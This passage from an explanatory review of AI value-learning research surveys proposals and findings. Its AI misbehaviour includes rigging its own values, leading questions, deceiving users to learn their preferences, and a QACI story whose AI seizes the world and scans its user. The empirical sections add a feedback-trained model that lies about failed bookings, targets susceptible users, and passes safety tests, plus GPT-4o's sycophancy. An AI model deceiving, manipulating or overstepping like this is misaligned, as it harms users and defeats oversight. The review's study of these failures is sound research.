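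The off-switch game shows when brain data would have this effect. In that game, a robot that was 80% sure an action was right still waited for a user who gave the wrong order 10% of the time. Suppose the robot first reads a favourable response from her brain, using a decoder that is 81% accurate about what is good for her. If the decoder's errors are unrelated to hers, the robot becomes 94% sure. If she then told it to stop, it would still be 65% sure the action was right, so it has no reason to wait for her order.

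The result is different if the decoder predicts her answer with only 81% accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues' does. A favourable reading then makes the robot 92% sure that the action is right, but an order to stop would still mean a 69% chance that it was wrong. The robot should wait, because once she answers, a noisy prediction of that answer adds no information. A perfect prediction would make waiting pointless, but the robot would then do exactly what she would have ordered. Brain data can lead it to overrule her only if they reveal something about her values that her answers leave out, as Long hopes they will.

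## Models of a person that answer in the person's place

If an assistant could predict what a person would say to any question, it could get her answers without asking her. This is still reading her values, even though the result looks like an answer. Several AI safety researchers have proposed basing a powerful AI's whole goal on such predictions, partly because a modelled person could spend a century thinking about what the AI should do, far longer than a real person could.

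### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces the idea of volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but leave him without a diamond. His *volition*, what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was, is box B. To work out a person's volition, an AI would start with a complete readout of their brain state, or an approximate model of their mind, and add what it knows about the world.

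The proposed AI would estimate what everyone alive would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they would like to be, and had matured together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. A wish counts for less if it is hard to predict (*spread*), contradicts itself (*muddle*), or would be hard to explain to the person as they are now (*distance*).

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to murder Steve and says Steve has to be stopped from hurting people. A look inside Fred's mind shows that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, letting the reading of Fred's mind override both what he says and what he decides.

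The AI resorts to asking when it can't read people's values. If spread and muddle are too high, a young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't yet made, it should keep the options open and wait.

Yudkowsky recommends a stricter rule between friends. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", his friend should accept that answer, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too fond of meddling. He thinks different precautions apply to an AI. He considers a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI, but could not steer it. However, even a good future would contain something that would horrify anyone alive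 today, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800.

One critic asked why the AI should extrapolate what humanity will want in a thousand years when it could wait a thousand years, ask, and get a better-informed answer. But the AI has to do something in the meantime, and the proposal was partly meant to help humanity survive that long. Yudkowsky describes it as emergency first aid, and as a first step that could replace itself with something else if people turned out to want that.

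### A goal defined by someone thinking

*Indirect normativity* (EA Forum) names the general approach of specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define such a goal exactly. The definition starts with a mathematical model of one person, fitted to the inputs and outputs of her mind. It places the modelled person in an imaginary room with an immensely powerful computer and as much time as she needs. The process ends by producing a number, which the AI's goal is to maximize. To set the number, she could use the computer to simulate the real world, including the AI, and rate what she sees.

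The AI only has to estimate the outcome of this process, because running it would take far too much computing. Parts of the outcome are easy to estimate. For example, almost anyone who thought about it would give a low rating to a world where everyone was dead. Christiano hoped that an AI as clever as its designers would realise it could learn about the imaginary person by watching real people or asking them. He also thought the definition didn't need to contain a full account of human values and could end in a modest instruction, such as to ask people when the time comes.

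Christiano called this the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

### Finding the user in the physical world

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, proposed a method that needs no imaginary room, called PreDCA ("precursor detection, classification and assistance"). The AI considers hypotheses about the whole universe, including which programs the universe is running, and a human brain counts as running a program. It first looks for precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. It then sets aside any that aren't human and rejects hypotheses in which a hostile agent is simulating everything. The user is roughly the remaining precursor in closest causal contact with the AI. The AI works out the utility function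 the user had before the AI was switched on, and pursues that.

To choose among possible utility functions, PreDCA scores each one by how good the person is at satisfying it and how simple it is:

score = −log₂ P(a random way of acting would satisfy it at least as well as hers) − bits needed to describe it

Suppose a traveller picks the cheapest of four hotels on each of ten trips. Someone choosing at random would do as well only about once in a million tries, which is worth 20 bits. If "spend as little as possible" takes 8 bits to describe, its score is 20 − 8 = 12. "Spend as much as possible" is equally long but gets 0 bits, because someone choosing at random would always do at least as well as she did, so its score is −8. The formula therefore rejects the reversed goal, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed would fit her behaviour equally well. It can do this because it includes the normative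 assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

One reader suspected that the formula would still select a strange goal, doing exactly what the person's brain would do, because nobody does that better than she does. If the traveller takes the cheapest hotel on only 70% of many trips, each trip adds about 0.64 bits to the score of "spend as little as possible" but 2 bits to the score of "do exactly what she would do". Describing her brain takes an enormous number of bits, but with enough choices the second goal would overtake the first. The AI would then treat all her mistakes as part of what she values.

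An AI using PreDCA asks people nothing unless the values it finds call for asking. PreDCA therefore has the problem of fully updated deference. Kosoy acknowledges this weakness and suggests that tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning might reduce the danger.

### One recorded day

Tamsin Leake's QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", drew on PreDCA but leaves the thinking to the person. In one version it works like this:

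1. The user's computer generates a gigabyte of random data and shows it to her. This file is the question.
2. She spends a day with it, then saves a file of her own, which is the answer. The AI does nothing until she has finished.
3. The AI starts. Its goal depends on what her answer would have been if the question file had instead contained a sentence such as "what should the utility function be?"
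4. On that imagined day, she reads the sentence and starts work. If she hasn't finished by the end of the day, she writes up her progress, and her notes become the question for another imagined day.
5. The chain ends when one of her answers gives a goal as a piece of mathematics. The AI pursues that goal as well as it can estimate it.

Her real answer barely matters, since she was replying to a file of random data. An AI that considers many possible universes can use the file to find the computer, the day and the person its goal refers to, because a particular gigabyte of random data is very unlikely to turn up twice by chance.

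Leake and Persson, who worked together at the research organisation Orthogonal, wrote out the mathematics. The AI considers pairs of short programs. The first splits a state of the world into the contents of the question file and everything else, and the second puts the world back together with different contents in the file. Simpler and faster pairs count for more. The AI then follows the laws of physics forward from the altered world until it finds an answer. The answer has to carry a long tag, which takes a lot of computing to produce from the answer and the question together. The tag presumably stops the AI from mistaking stray data for her reply.

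One reader objected that a day spent on random data would reveal very little of what is in a brain. Leake replied that the AI needs the files only to locate the user, and could then learn about her in other ways. In a story Leake wrote to illustrate the plan, the AI scans the brain of its user, Cindy. It also takes over the world and turns large uninhabited areas into computers to improve its estimate of what she would have answered. Cindy knows about the plan, but nothing in it makes the AI ask her before the scan. The AI would refrain from scanning her only if it guessed that the scan would conflict with the goal at the end of the chain.

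The four proposals combine asking and reading in different ways:

| Proposal | What a real person tells the AI | What the AI reads or models | Who works out the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Programmers help when it is too unsure, and a judge may say no | The minds of everyone alive | The AI, by extrapolating |
| Christiano's definition | Nothing required, though it may ask in order to learn about the model | One person's mind | The modelled person |
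| PreDCA | Nothing required | The program that was the user before the AI started | The AI, by formula |
| QACI | One reply to a meaningless file | What the user would have replied to a real question | The modelled user, over many imagined days |

### Whether the modelled person would stay reliable

An AI that gets its goal from a living person has a motive to influence her. QACI and PreDCA remove this motive by choosing a user who existed before the AI did. The AI cannot change what she valued before it existed or what she would have written then. If it tampered with its own simulation of her, it would only get a worse estimate of those facts.

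This protects the estimate but not the user. Kosoy noted that even taking people apart wouldn't change which programs were running before the AI started, so the AI would leave people alone only if the values it had already found required it to. If the user changes her mind afterwards, her new opinion counts only as much as her earlier self would have wanted.

In Christiano's proposal, the AI might influence the modelled person more subtly, through what she expects it to do. She may reason about the AI, which has an incentive to get her to produce a goal that is easy to achieve. One participant in the discussion replied that she should ignore the AI until she knows how to model it safely, which reverses the usual advice to confine the AI.

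She might also fail without any interference. Suppose that on one imagined day in 100,000 she is hit by a truck or spills coffee on the keyboard. A chain of 100,000 days would then have only a 37% chance of avoiding every accident, and one critic had in mind chains of millions of days. Leake suggested putting 1,000 slightly different versions of each question to 1,000 copies of the user and discarding garbled answers. This would deal with accidents that affect one copy at a time, but would help much less with a mistake that all the copies are prone to make or a bad idea that spreads through the chain. Leake's only answer to the problem of a spreading idea was that it seemed unlikely.

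The critic also pointed out that someone else in the simulated world might build a dangerous AI, which could seize the answer file. Leake hoped this wouldn't happen on any of the simulated days.

Another critic argued that people can already describe how an imagined deliberation might go wrong, such as through social pressure or an unnatural environment warping the participants. If so, its result can't be the *definition* of human values, because we would know what it meant for the result to be mistaken. Christiano's approach was to let the deliberation continue until it had probably settled, but people can also settle on a delusion. Yudkowsky had tried to avoid part of this problem by extrapolating people together, since someone who makes every decision alone in a padded cell may not become wiser.

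### Whether the model would be right where it matters

Small errors might ruin a model of a brain. Christiano thought this sensitivity could help, because a model with a serious mistake would make wrong predictions that observers would soon notice. His argument is good for everyday behaviour but weaker for the conclusions someone would reach after a century of thought, since no observation of the real person would reveal them.

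The definition of the question could also be wrong. The AI researcher Abram Demski asked Leake how QACI would determine what the world would have been like if it had contained a different file. If the formula picks out the wrong imaginary world, a more powerful AI will only calculate the wrong answer more accurately. Leake agreed that the formula might locate the wrong thing and was working on ways to prevent this.

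A sceptic doubted that the AI would be careful before it had a good estimate, while it was taking over the world to get more computing power. Leake replied that the AI would know its user probably dislikes damage, whatever else she wants, but the sceptic wasn't persuaded. Assistance games rest on the same hope that uncertainty will make an AI careful. Another reader came to think the plan workable but worried that the AI might be so cautious that it would never act.

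### Whether the model would be someone

A simulation detailed enough to think in a person's place might have experiences of its own. If the AI ran QACI's imagined days in full, a million of them would contain about 2,700 years of human life, or 2.7 million years with 1,000 copies per day. The AI might also simulate unpleasant situations to see how the person would react.

Yudkowsky pointed out in 2004 that he could imagine people, at least roughly, without creating them. A ban on conscious simulations might limit how well an AI could predict individuals but still let it predict humanity as a whole. For example, the AI might be 99% confident that 78% to 82% of people would agree with a proposition. But he worried that the ban could bias the results, particularly about which simulations are conscious.

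His 2008 essay *Nonperson Predicates* proposes a test to run on models of people. The test must return 1 for any person and can return either 1 or 0 for anything else, so a 0 guarantees that the model isn't a person, while a 1 leaves the question open. A test that always returned 1 would meet this requirement but would be useless, because it would never clear a model. Designers would need several tests that together quickly clear most of the models an AI uses. A formula that predicts hotel bookings from prices should be easy to clear, while a model that can deliberate for a century on someone's behalf would be among the hardest.

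Leake made several replies. The AI might manage with rough guesses instead of detailed simulations. Its goal would cover its own computations as well as the outside world, so it would have a reason to avoid such simulations if the user's values condemned them. However, it might have to run some before it knew that. It could also save the copies, or recreate them later, and let them live in the good world they had helped create. Speaking as the user, Leake would probably accept the copies' deaths for a better chance of saving the world. It is less clear that someone can accept this on behalf of copies who might come to disagree.

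### Interviews with a thousand people

Language models can already simulate individuals crudely, and researchers can check the simulations against the real people. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They gave a language model each participant's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to imitate that person. They compared the model's answers with the participant's on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

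The simulations chose the same answer as the participant 69% of the time. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81% of the time. Park and colleagues divided 69 by 81 and reported an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this isn't a raw rate of agreement and that it covers only questionnaires and set tasks. A model given only a participant's age, gender, race and politics scored 71% on the same scale, so the interview added about 14 points.

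Park and colleagues have since revised the paper to use a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. It predicts people's answers with a raw accuracy of 60.4% from demographics alone, 69.4% from the interview, and 72.8% from the interview plus other survey answers. People match their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and give a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For the other half, the model presumably relies mostly on what similar people tend to say.

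The simulations did worse on choices that involved real money. Participants played five economic games, including one in which they decided how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations built from interviews missed a participant's choice by 0.28 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by the same amount. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21. Adding surveys to the interviews didn't help, and the simulations acted more like players trying to maximise their earnings than the participants did. So a model can reproduce much of what someone says about herself and still predict poorly how she weighs her own interests against other people's.

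### Digital twins

Researchers and companies call a simulation of a particular person a digital twin. One widely used dataset, Twin-2K-500, contains over 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions each. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the dataset's first twins were 71.7% accurate, about 88% of the accuracy people achieved when repeating their own answers, and reproduced about half of the behavioural effects tested. But that test used well-known surveys and experiments, which the language model may have seen in training, and didn't check how well a model would do with only basic facts about each person.

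A much larger test fills both gaps. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the dataset's participants to take part in 19 new studies and gave their digital twins the same questions. They measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. Accuracy is 1 minus the average difference between the twin's and the person's answers, as a share of the answer scale. Correlation measures how well the twins capture differences between people.

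| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with answers picked at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing, with the model's default answers | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions, including the 14 facts | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers didn't make the twins significantly more accurate than the 14 facts did. They improved the correlation, which can happen without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate something 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic simulations might give 3 for both, and full twins might give 3 and 5. Each answer is still off by one, but the twins put the two people in the right order. The twins' correlation is still no higher than the one a social media platform reported for its predictions of users' survey answers.

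The twins' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues calculate is about as good an estimate as asking ten people. This is some evidence that a population won't be much easier to predict than its members, since errors that all the twins share don't cancel out when averaged.

The errors also follow a pattern. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The twins answered more factual questions correctly than the people they represented and made fewer common reasoning errors. Their answers were also more favourable to hiring algorithms and rated online targeting as less intrusive. An assistant that used a twin to predict whether its user would mind being read might therefore get too favourable an answer.

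Park and colleagues looked for the same distortions in their revised study. Simulations based on demographics showed most of them, but simulations based on both interviews and surveys closed about half of the gap on seven of the eight measures, all except excessive rationality. The simulations based on both agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with the model's default answers 64% of the time, while Peng and colleagues had found their twins closer to the default. The newer model or the interviews may explain the difference. Another possible reason is that survey answers predict other survey answers well, whereas Peng and colleagues' studies used new material. A value learner would use a twin mainly for new situations, so Peng and colleagues' test is probably closer to that use.

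Most of the other recent results are also discouraging. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personalities from their writing, and found that the models' estimates were often close to the estimates they would give for anyone. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a benchmark on which giving an ordinary chat model a description of a person didn't improve its predictions of that person. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) reports a more favourable result, with full descriptions predicting people's ratings of marketing material better than demographics did. The digital twins in that study were still more deliberate in their thinking than the people they represented.

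A twin can also match a person's style better than their views. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a test of models that imitated a volunteer using ten years of their private messages. The volunteer's acquaintances could tell the imitations from the real replies, but strangers were fooled far more often. Training a model on the messages captured the volunteer's chat style best, but letting it look up old messages worked better for opinions and preferences. So sounding like someone is weak evidence that a model has their values right.

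### Patients who cannot answer

If a person can still speak, the alternative to using a twin is to ask her. When a patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia, doctors usually ask a relative what she would have chosen, so the alternative is the relative's guess. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed studies in which patients and their chosen or likely decision-makers answered the same questions about hypothetical treatments. The decision-makers correctly predicted the patient's answer 68% of the time, and they were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed her wishes with them.

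Wendler and the bioethicist Annette Rid proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use the choices of people with similar characteristics to estimate what a patient wants. Critics objected that even an accurate predictor would not respect the patient's autonomy, because it relies on other people's preferences and ignores her own reasons. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version to meet this objection. They would train a language model on material from the patient herself, such as her emails, social media posts, medical records and earlier treatment decisions. She could also answer questions for it while she was well, in which case it would rely partly on asking her.

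Earp and colleagues described a system that could be built but reported no tests of one, so there was no accuracy figure to compare with the relatives' 68%. The 69% from the interview study isn't comparable, because its survey questions had almost four possible answers on average, while many treatment decisions have two. The twin experiments also raise a doubt about the reply to the critics. If a model's answers depend mostly on a person's demographics and little on the 500 things it was given about her, the personalised predictor would behave much like the impersonal one while appearing to represent her in particular.

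A predictor could still help relatives without replacing them. Suppose it is right 70% of the time, a daughter is right 68% of the time, and their errors are independent. They would agree in 57% of cases, and when they agreed, they would be right 83% of the time. When they disagreed, the predictor would be right only 52% of the time, so it would give the doctor almost no reason to overrule the daughter. Their errors probably overlap, though, for instance when both rely on what the patient said before she was ill, and that would make their agreement less reassuring.

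Some objections would apply even to an accurate model. Many patients may want their family to decide, even if the family is more likely than the model to get their wishes wrong. The patient was also healthy when she wrote her old messages. People without a disability often judge life with one to be worse than disabled people do, so a model might correctly predict what the patient would have said five years ago and be wrong about what she would want now. Researchers can test these systems only on people who can answer, usually about illnesses they don't have. If the patient can never communicate again, nobody will find out whether the prediction was right.

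## When the learner changes the people it reads

Most value-learning designs, unlike QACI and PreDCA, learn from people the AI can still influence. If a system scores its results by the values it ends up learning, it can raise its score by serving the person better or by learning values that are easier to satisfy.

### Choosing the answer

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that is split 50–50 on whether to value cakes or deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers first. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

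If the agent can't predict the answer, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks. But if it can predict that the programmers will say "cake", asking would lead to one cake, worth 1, so it avoids the question and causes the deaths. The prediction doesn't change its values, because only an actual answer can. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, the same prediction would lead it to ask.

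An agent could also influence the answer it receives. Armstrong suggests that it might choose whom to ask, wait until people are tired, or use leading questions. In extreme cases it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself a favorable answer.

Suppose the hotel assistant asks each traveller whether she cares more about price or quiet, and takes her answer as final. It scores 10 when a traveller says "price", because cheap hotels are easy to find, but only 4 when she says "quiet", because quiet hotels are scarce. Half of travellers actually want a low price and half want quiet, and a cheap hotel is worth nothing to those who want quiet. Everyone answers truthfully if the question is neutral. But if the assistant asks, "Most people just want a good price, don't you?", 80% of those who want quiet agree.

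| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers who say "price" | 50% | 90% |
| Assistant's average score | 7 | 9.4 |
| Average benefit to travellers | 7 | 5.4 |

The leading question raises the assistant's score by 2.4 and leaves travellers 1.6 worse off. An assistant that treated the reply as evidence would have no incentive to ask it. Someone who agreed with the leading question would have only a 56% chance of caring more about price, so the assistant's expected score would be 5.4 with that question and 7 with a neutral one. Dewey's rule allows either design, because it doesn't specify how the system assigns probabilities to the candidate utility functions.

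Armstrong proposes a condition that would rule out the first design, called conservation of expected ethics:

expected P(U is correct) after any action = P(U is correct) now

The neutral question meets this condition. It moves the probability of "price" to 0 or 1, but the average stays at 0.5. The leading question fails because it raises the average to 0.9. The condition also has to hold given any fact the agent might learn. Suppose the first agent doesn't know whether cakes or deaths are easier to produce, and expects to hear that the harder option is the moral one. Its average probability for each would stay at 0.5, but it would still avoid hearing the answer, because it could then produce only one of whatever it valued.

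### Rigging and influence

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) distinguish two ways a learning process can go wrong. A process is *riggable* if the agent's actions can shift, on average, which reward function it learns. It is *influenceable* if what the agent learns depends on anything other than already settled facts about its environment. Every riggable process is influenceable, but the reverse isn't always true.

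For example, a coin flip decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent earns reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to be rewarded for the other side winning instead. Either way, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win and a 50% chance of being rewarded for a black win, so it hasn't rigged the process. But it will choose the swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

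In simulations, Armstrong and colleagues trained a robot that must become either a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1. It learns which is right by walking to one of its parents and asking, and each step reduces its reward by 0.1. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and compared this robot with another that pursued whatever she would have said.

| What the parents would say | What the riggable or influenceable robot does | Its true reward | True reward of the other robot |
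|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, though it can predict her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and becomes a banker | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unpredictable | Asks the father, because he is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the robot makes a pointless trip because it can get the banker's reward function only by hearing the answer. It would still ask the mother if doing so carried an extra penalty of 1 under both reward functions. A riggable agent may therefore accept a loss under every reward function it is considering. The hotel assistant would likewise give up as much as 2.4 to ask its leading question.

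The second robot illustrates the proposed remedy. If people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward they write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the note itself. Forging a note gains it nothing if they instead tell it to maximise what they *would* have written had they never switched it on. Similarly, the hotel assistant could pursue what the traveller would have said if asked a neutral question.

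This remedy has drawbacks. Once the assistant has asked a leading question, it can find out how she would have answered a neutral one only by modelling her, so protecting the answer from manipulation may require reading her more. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To rule out rigging, designers would have to settle much more in advance and lose some of the benefit of being able to correct the system later.

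Armstrong's earlier paper offers another remedy, which is to compensate the agent whenever people change its values. If it switches from values u to values v, its score becomes:

new score = v − expected v if the change succeeds + expected u if the change fails

The agent then gains nothing by blocking the change or encouraging it. But it also has no reason to preserve the mechanism that lets people change its values, and it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

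### Hiding something to see what she chooses

An assistant may also have reason to mislead someone whose goals it shares completely. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study assistance games in which the human and the assistant each see only part of the situation. They say the assistant interferes with the human's observations if it could have taken another action that had the same effects on the world and gave the human strictly more information.

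In one example, a user has to pick one of two computers for a job. She cares a lot whether a computer is built around graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little whether the processors are made by AMD or Intel. The assistant doesn't know her preferences, but it will later have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her. Both of today's computers are CPU machines. If she sees their true specifications, she will choose by brand, and the assistant won't learn whether she prefers GPUs or CPUs. So it makes one of them look like a GPU machine and watches which she picks.

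The false display serves the same purpose as a question. Suppose the right type of machine is worth 10 to her and the right brand is worth 1. Because of the disguise, she gets her preferred brand only half the time, an average loss of 0.5. But the assistant's later choice is worth 10 to her, instead of the average of 5 it would be worth if the assistant guessed, so she gains overall.

This incentive depends on her picking whichever machine looks better. If she played optimally, she could use her choice as a code, taking the first machine if she generally preferred GPUs and the second if she preferred CPUs. The assistant could then show her the truth and still learn what it needed. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, because the two would have to agree on the code beforehand and she would have to ignore which machine she wanted today.

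Letting the person communicate her preferences directly is more practical. When she and the assistant can exchange messages freely, there is provably an optimal plan in which she chooses naturally and the assistant hides nothing. Letting only the assistant send messages is not enough.

The proof assumes that sending messages doesn't lower her payoff. If answering a question lowered it by 1, the disguise, which lowers it by 0.5, would be the better option again. Emmons and colleagues have in mind assistants that make many decisions, where asking every time would be cumbersome. The comparison of payoffs also leaves out any harm to her from being misled.

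The paper's two other incentives to interfere don't involve learning her preferences:

| Purpose | Example | What removes the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Learn what she wants | Make a CPU machine look like a GPU machine | She can tell the assistant, or she plays optimally |
| Share what the assistant knows | Hide software versions that won't work on her system | The assistant can tell her directly |
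| Prevent mistakes | Show a short summary in place of a full manual | She chooses without error |

The second case is hardly interference if she knows what the assistant is doing. She learns more from a list with only the incompatible versions removed than from the full list. This defense doesn't apply to the disguised machine, because there the assistant is withholding information from her to get information for itself.

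In the third case, she chooses between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while the summary leaves out the amount. Under the exponential rule, people make more mistakes when the difference seems small, so she gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The summary's small advantage depends on this model of human error. The paper's simulations cover only the second and third incentives, so its evidence for the disguised question is theoretical.

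### Which version of the person to serve

So far we have assumed that the user's preferences are fixed. If an assistant changes what she wants, it may know her new preferences perfectly and still have done something objectionable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models people whose preferences change over time, partly because of what an AI does.

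In the paper's main example, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first one is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that is worth 100. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur gains by converting him if it expects to make at least three recommendations. Bob would now object to being converted, but once converted he would object if the system stopped showing him conspiracy theories.

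Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no course of action is best according to every version of the person that could come about. Most people would probably side with the original Bob. But the same numbers could describe someone who hates his first piano lesson and loves all the later ones, and many people would want an assistant to encourage him. Since the numbers are identical, we can't use them to explain why one change seems bad and the other good. A system that knew exactly what every version of Bob wanted would still need a normative assumption to choose between them.

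The paper compares eight possible rules for making this choice and finds problems with all of them.

| Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| The person at the end | Rewards converting him even for a single recommendation |
| The person at the start | Can lock in views he would have outgrown |
| The person as he would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping him develop better, and can still lead to harmful influence |
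| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often allows the AI to do nothing |
| The person now, ignoring later effects | Can reward clickbait and makes the AI less capable |
| One version chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version, with none worse off than without the AI | Often allows the AI to do nothing |

The paper gives coherent extrapolated volition as one example of choosing a single correct version of the person. An assistant that serves the person as he was at the start can still have a reason to change him. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even after he came to want something else.

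These examples are simple, and Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people do manage to help friends whose preferences change. Their model can't directly represent people's views on how their preferences change. Bob might accept being persuaded by a good argument but not by a feed designed to keep him watching. An assistant could ask him about this in advance, although he might reject his answer after his preferences change.

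### What happened when language models learned from users' reactions

A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings has an instrumental control incentive if it can get them by influencing users as well as by helping them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models.

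In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed, and users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In a therapy setting, users gave good ratings when the chatbot supported harmful plans such as drug use, and it learned to encourage such plans.

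The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users susceptible in this way. The model learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity, it scored about the same as before training.

Two attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, it stopped the lies but left the model discouraging people from booking, which is harder to detect.

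Because the researchers built the susceptibility into the simulated users, the experiment can't show how many real people would respond this way. It also mostly shows a model exploiting ratings rather than changing anyone's values. The case closest to changing values involved users unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of the users went ahead. Williams and colleagues describe that set-up as unrealistic because users gave higher ratings later if they had made the harmful choice.

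In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it. The rollout finished on 25 April, and the company began reversing it three days later.

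In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But the update had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

Other evidence comes from reactions to deployed chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained partly to earn "Love Reactions". Users had often given these to messages such as "bye, sending love!", and the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% when this reward had the most weight. More worryingly, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users, by weakening their judgement or control, received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Training on those ratings could therefore make such conversations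 more common.

### How much of the problem comes from people's preferences

Researchers disagree about whether human preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting earlier findings. One group found sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, but a later test of OpenAI's models of that kind didn't reproduce the result.

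Yang and colleagues' result makes it unlikely that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in these three models. It is weaker evidence about live ratings, because the models learned from prepared datasets, while OpenAI's update used the reactions of people talking to ChatGPT.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that people in three datasets chose the more agreeable of two answers more often than the less agreeable one. The differences were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, measured as shares of all comparisons. But agreement was often appropriate because the user was right.

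The results differed more when users made moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' grading model labelled as wrong. In Chatbot Arena, the difference was 23.4 points in favour of agreement. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators from five countries to study diverse values, it was 2.3 points against. Chatbot Arena may be the better guide to live feedback, since its voters rate answers to their own messages, much as users do when they press a thumbs-up button.

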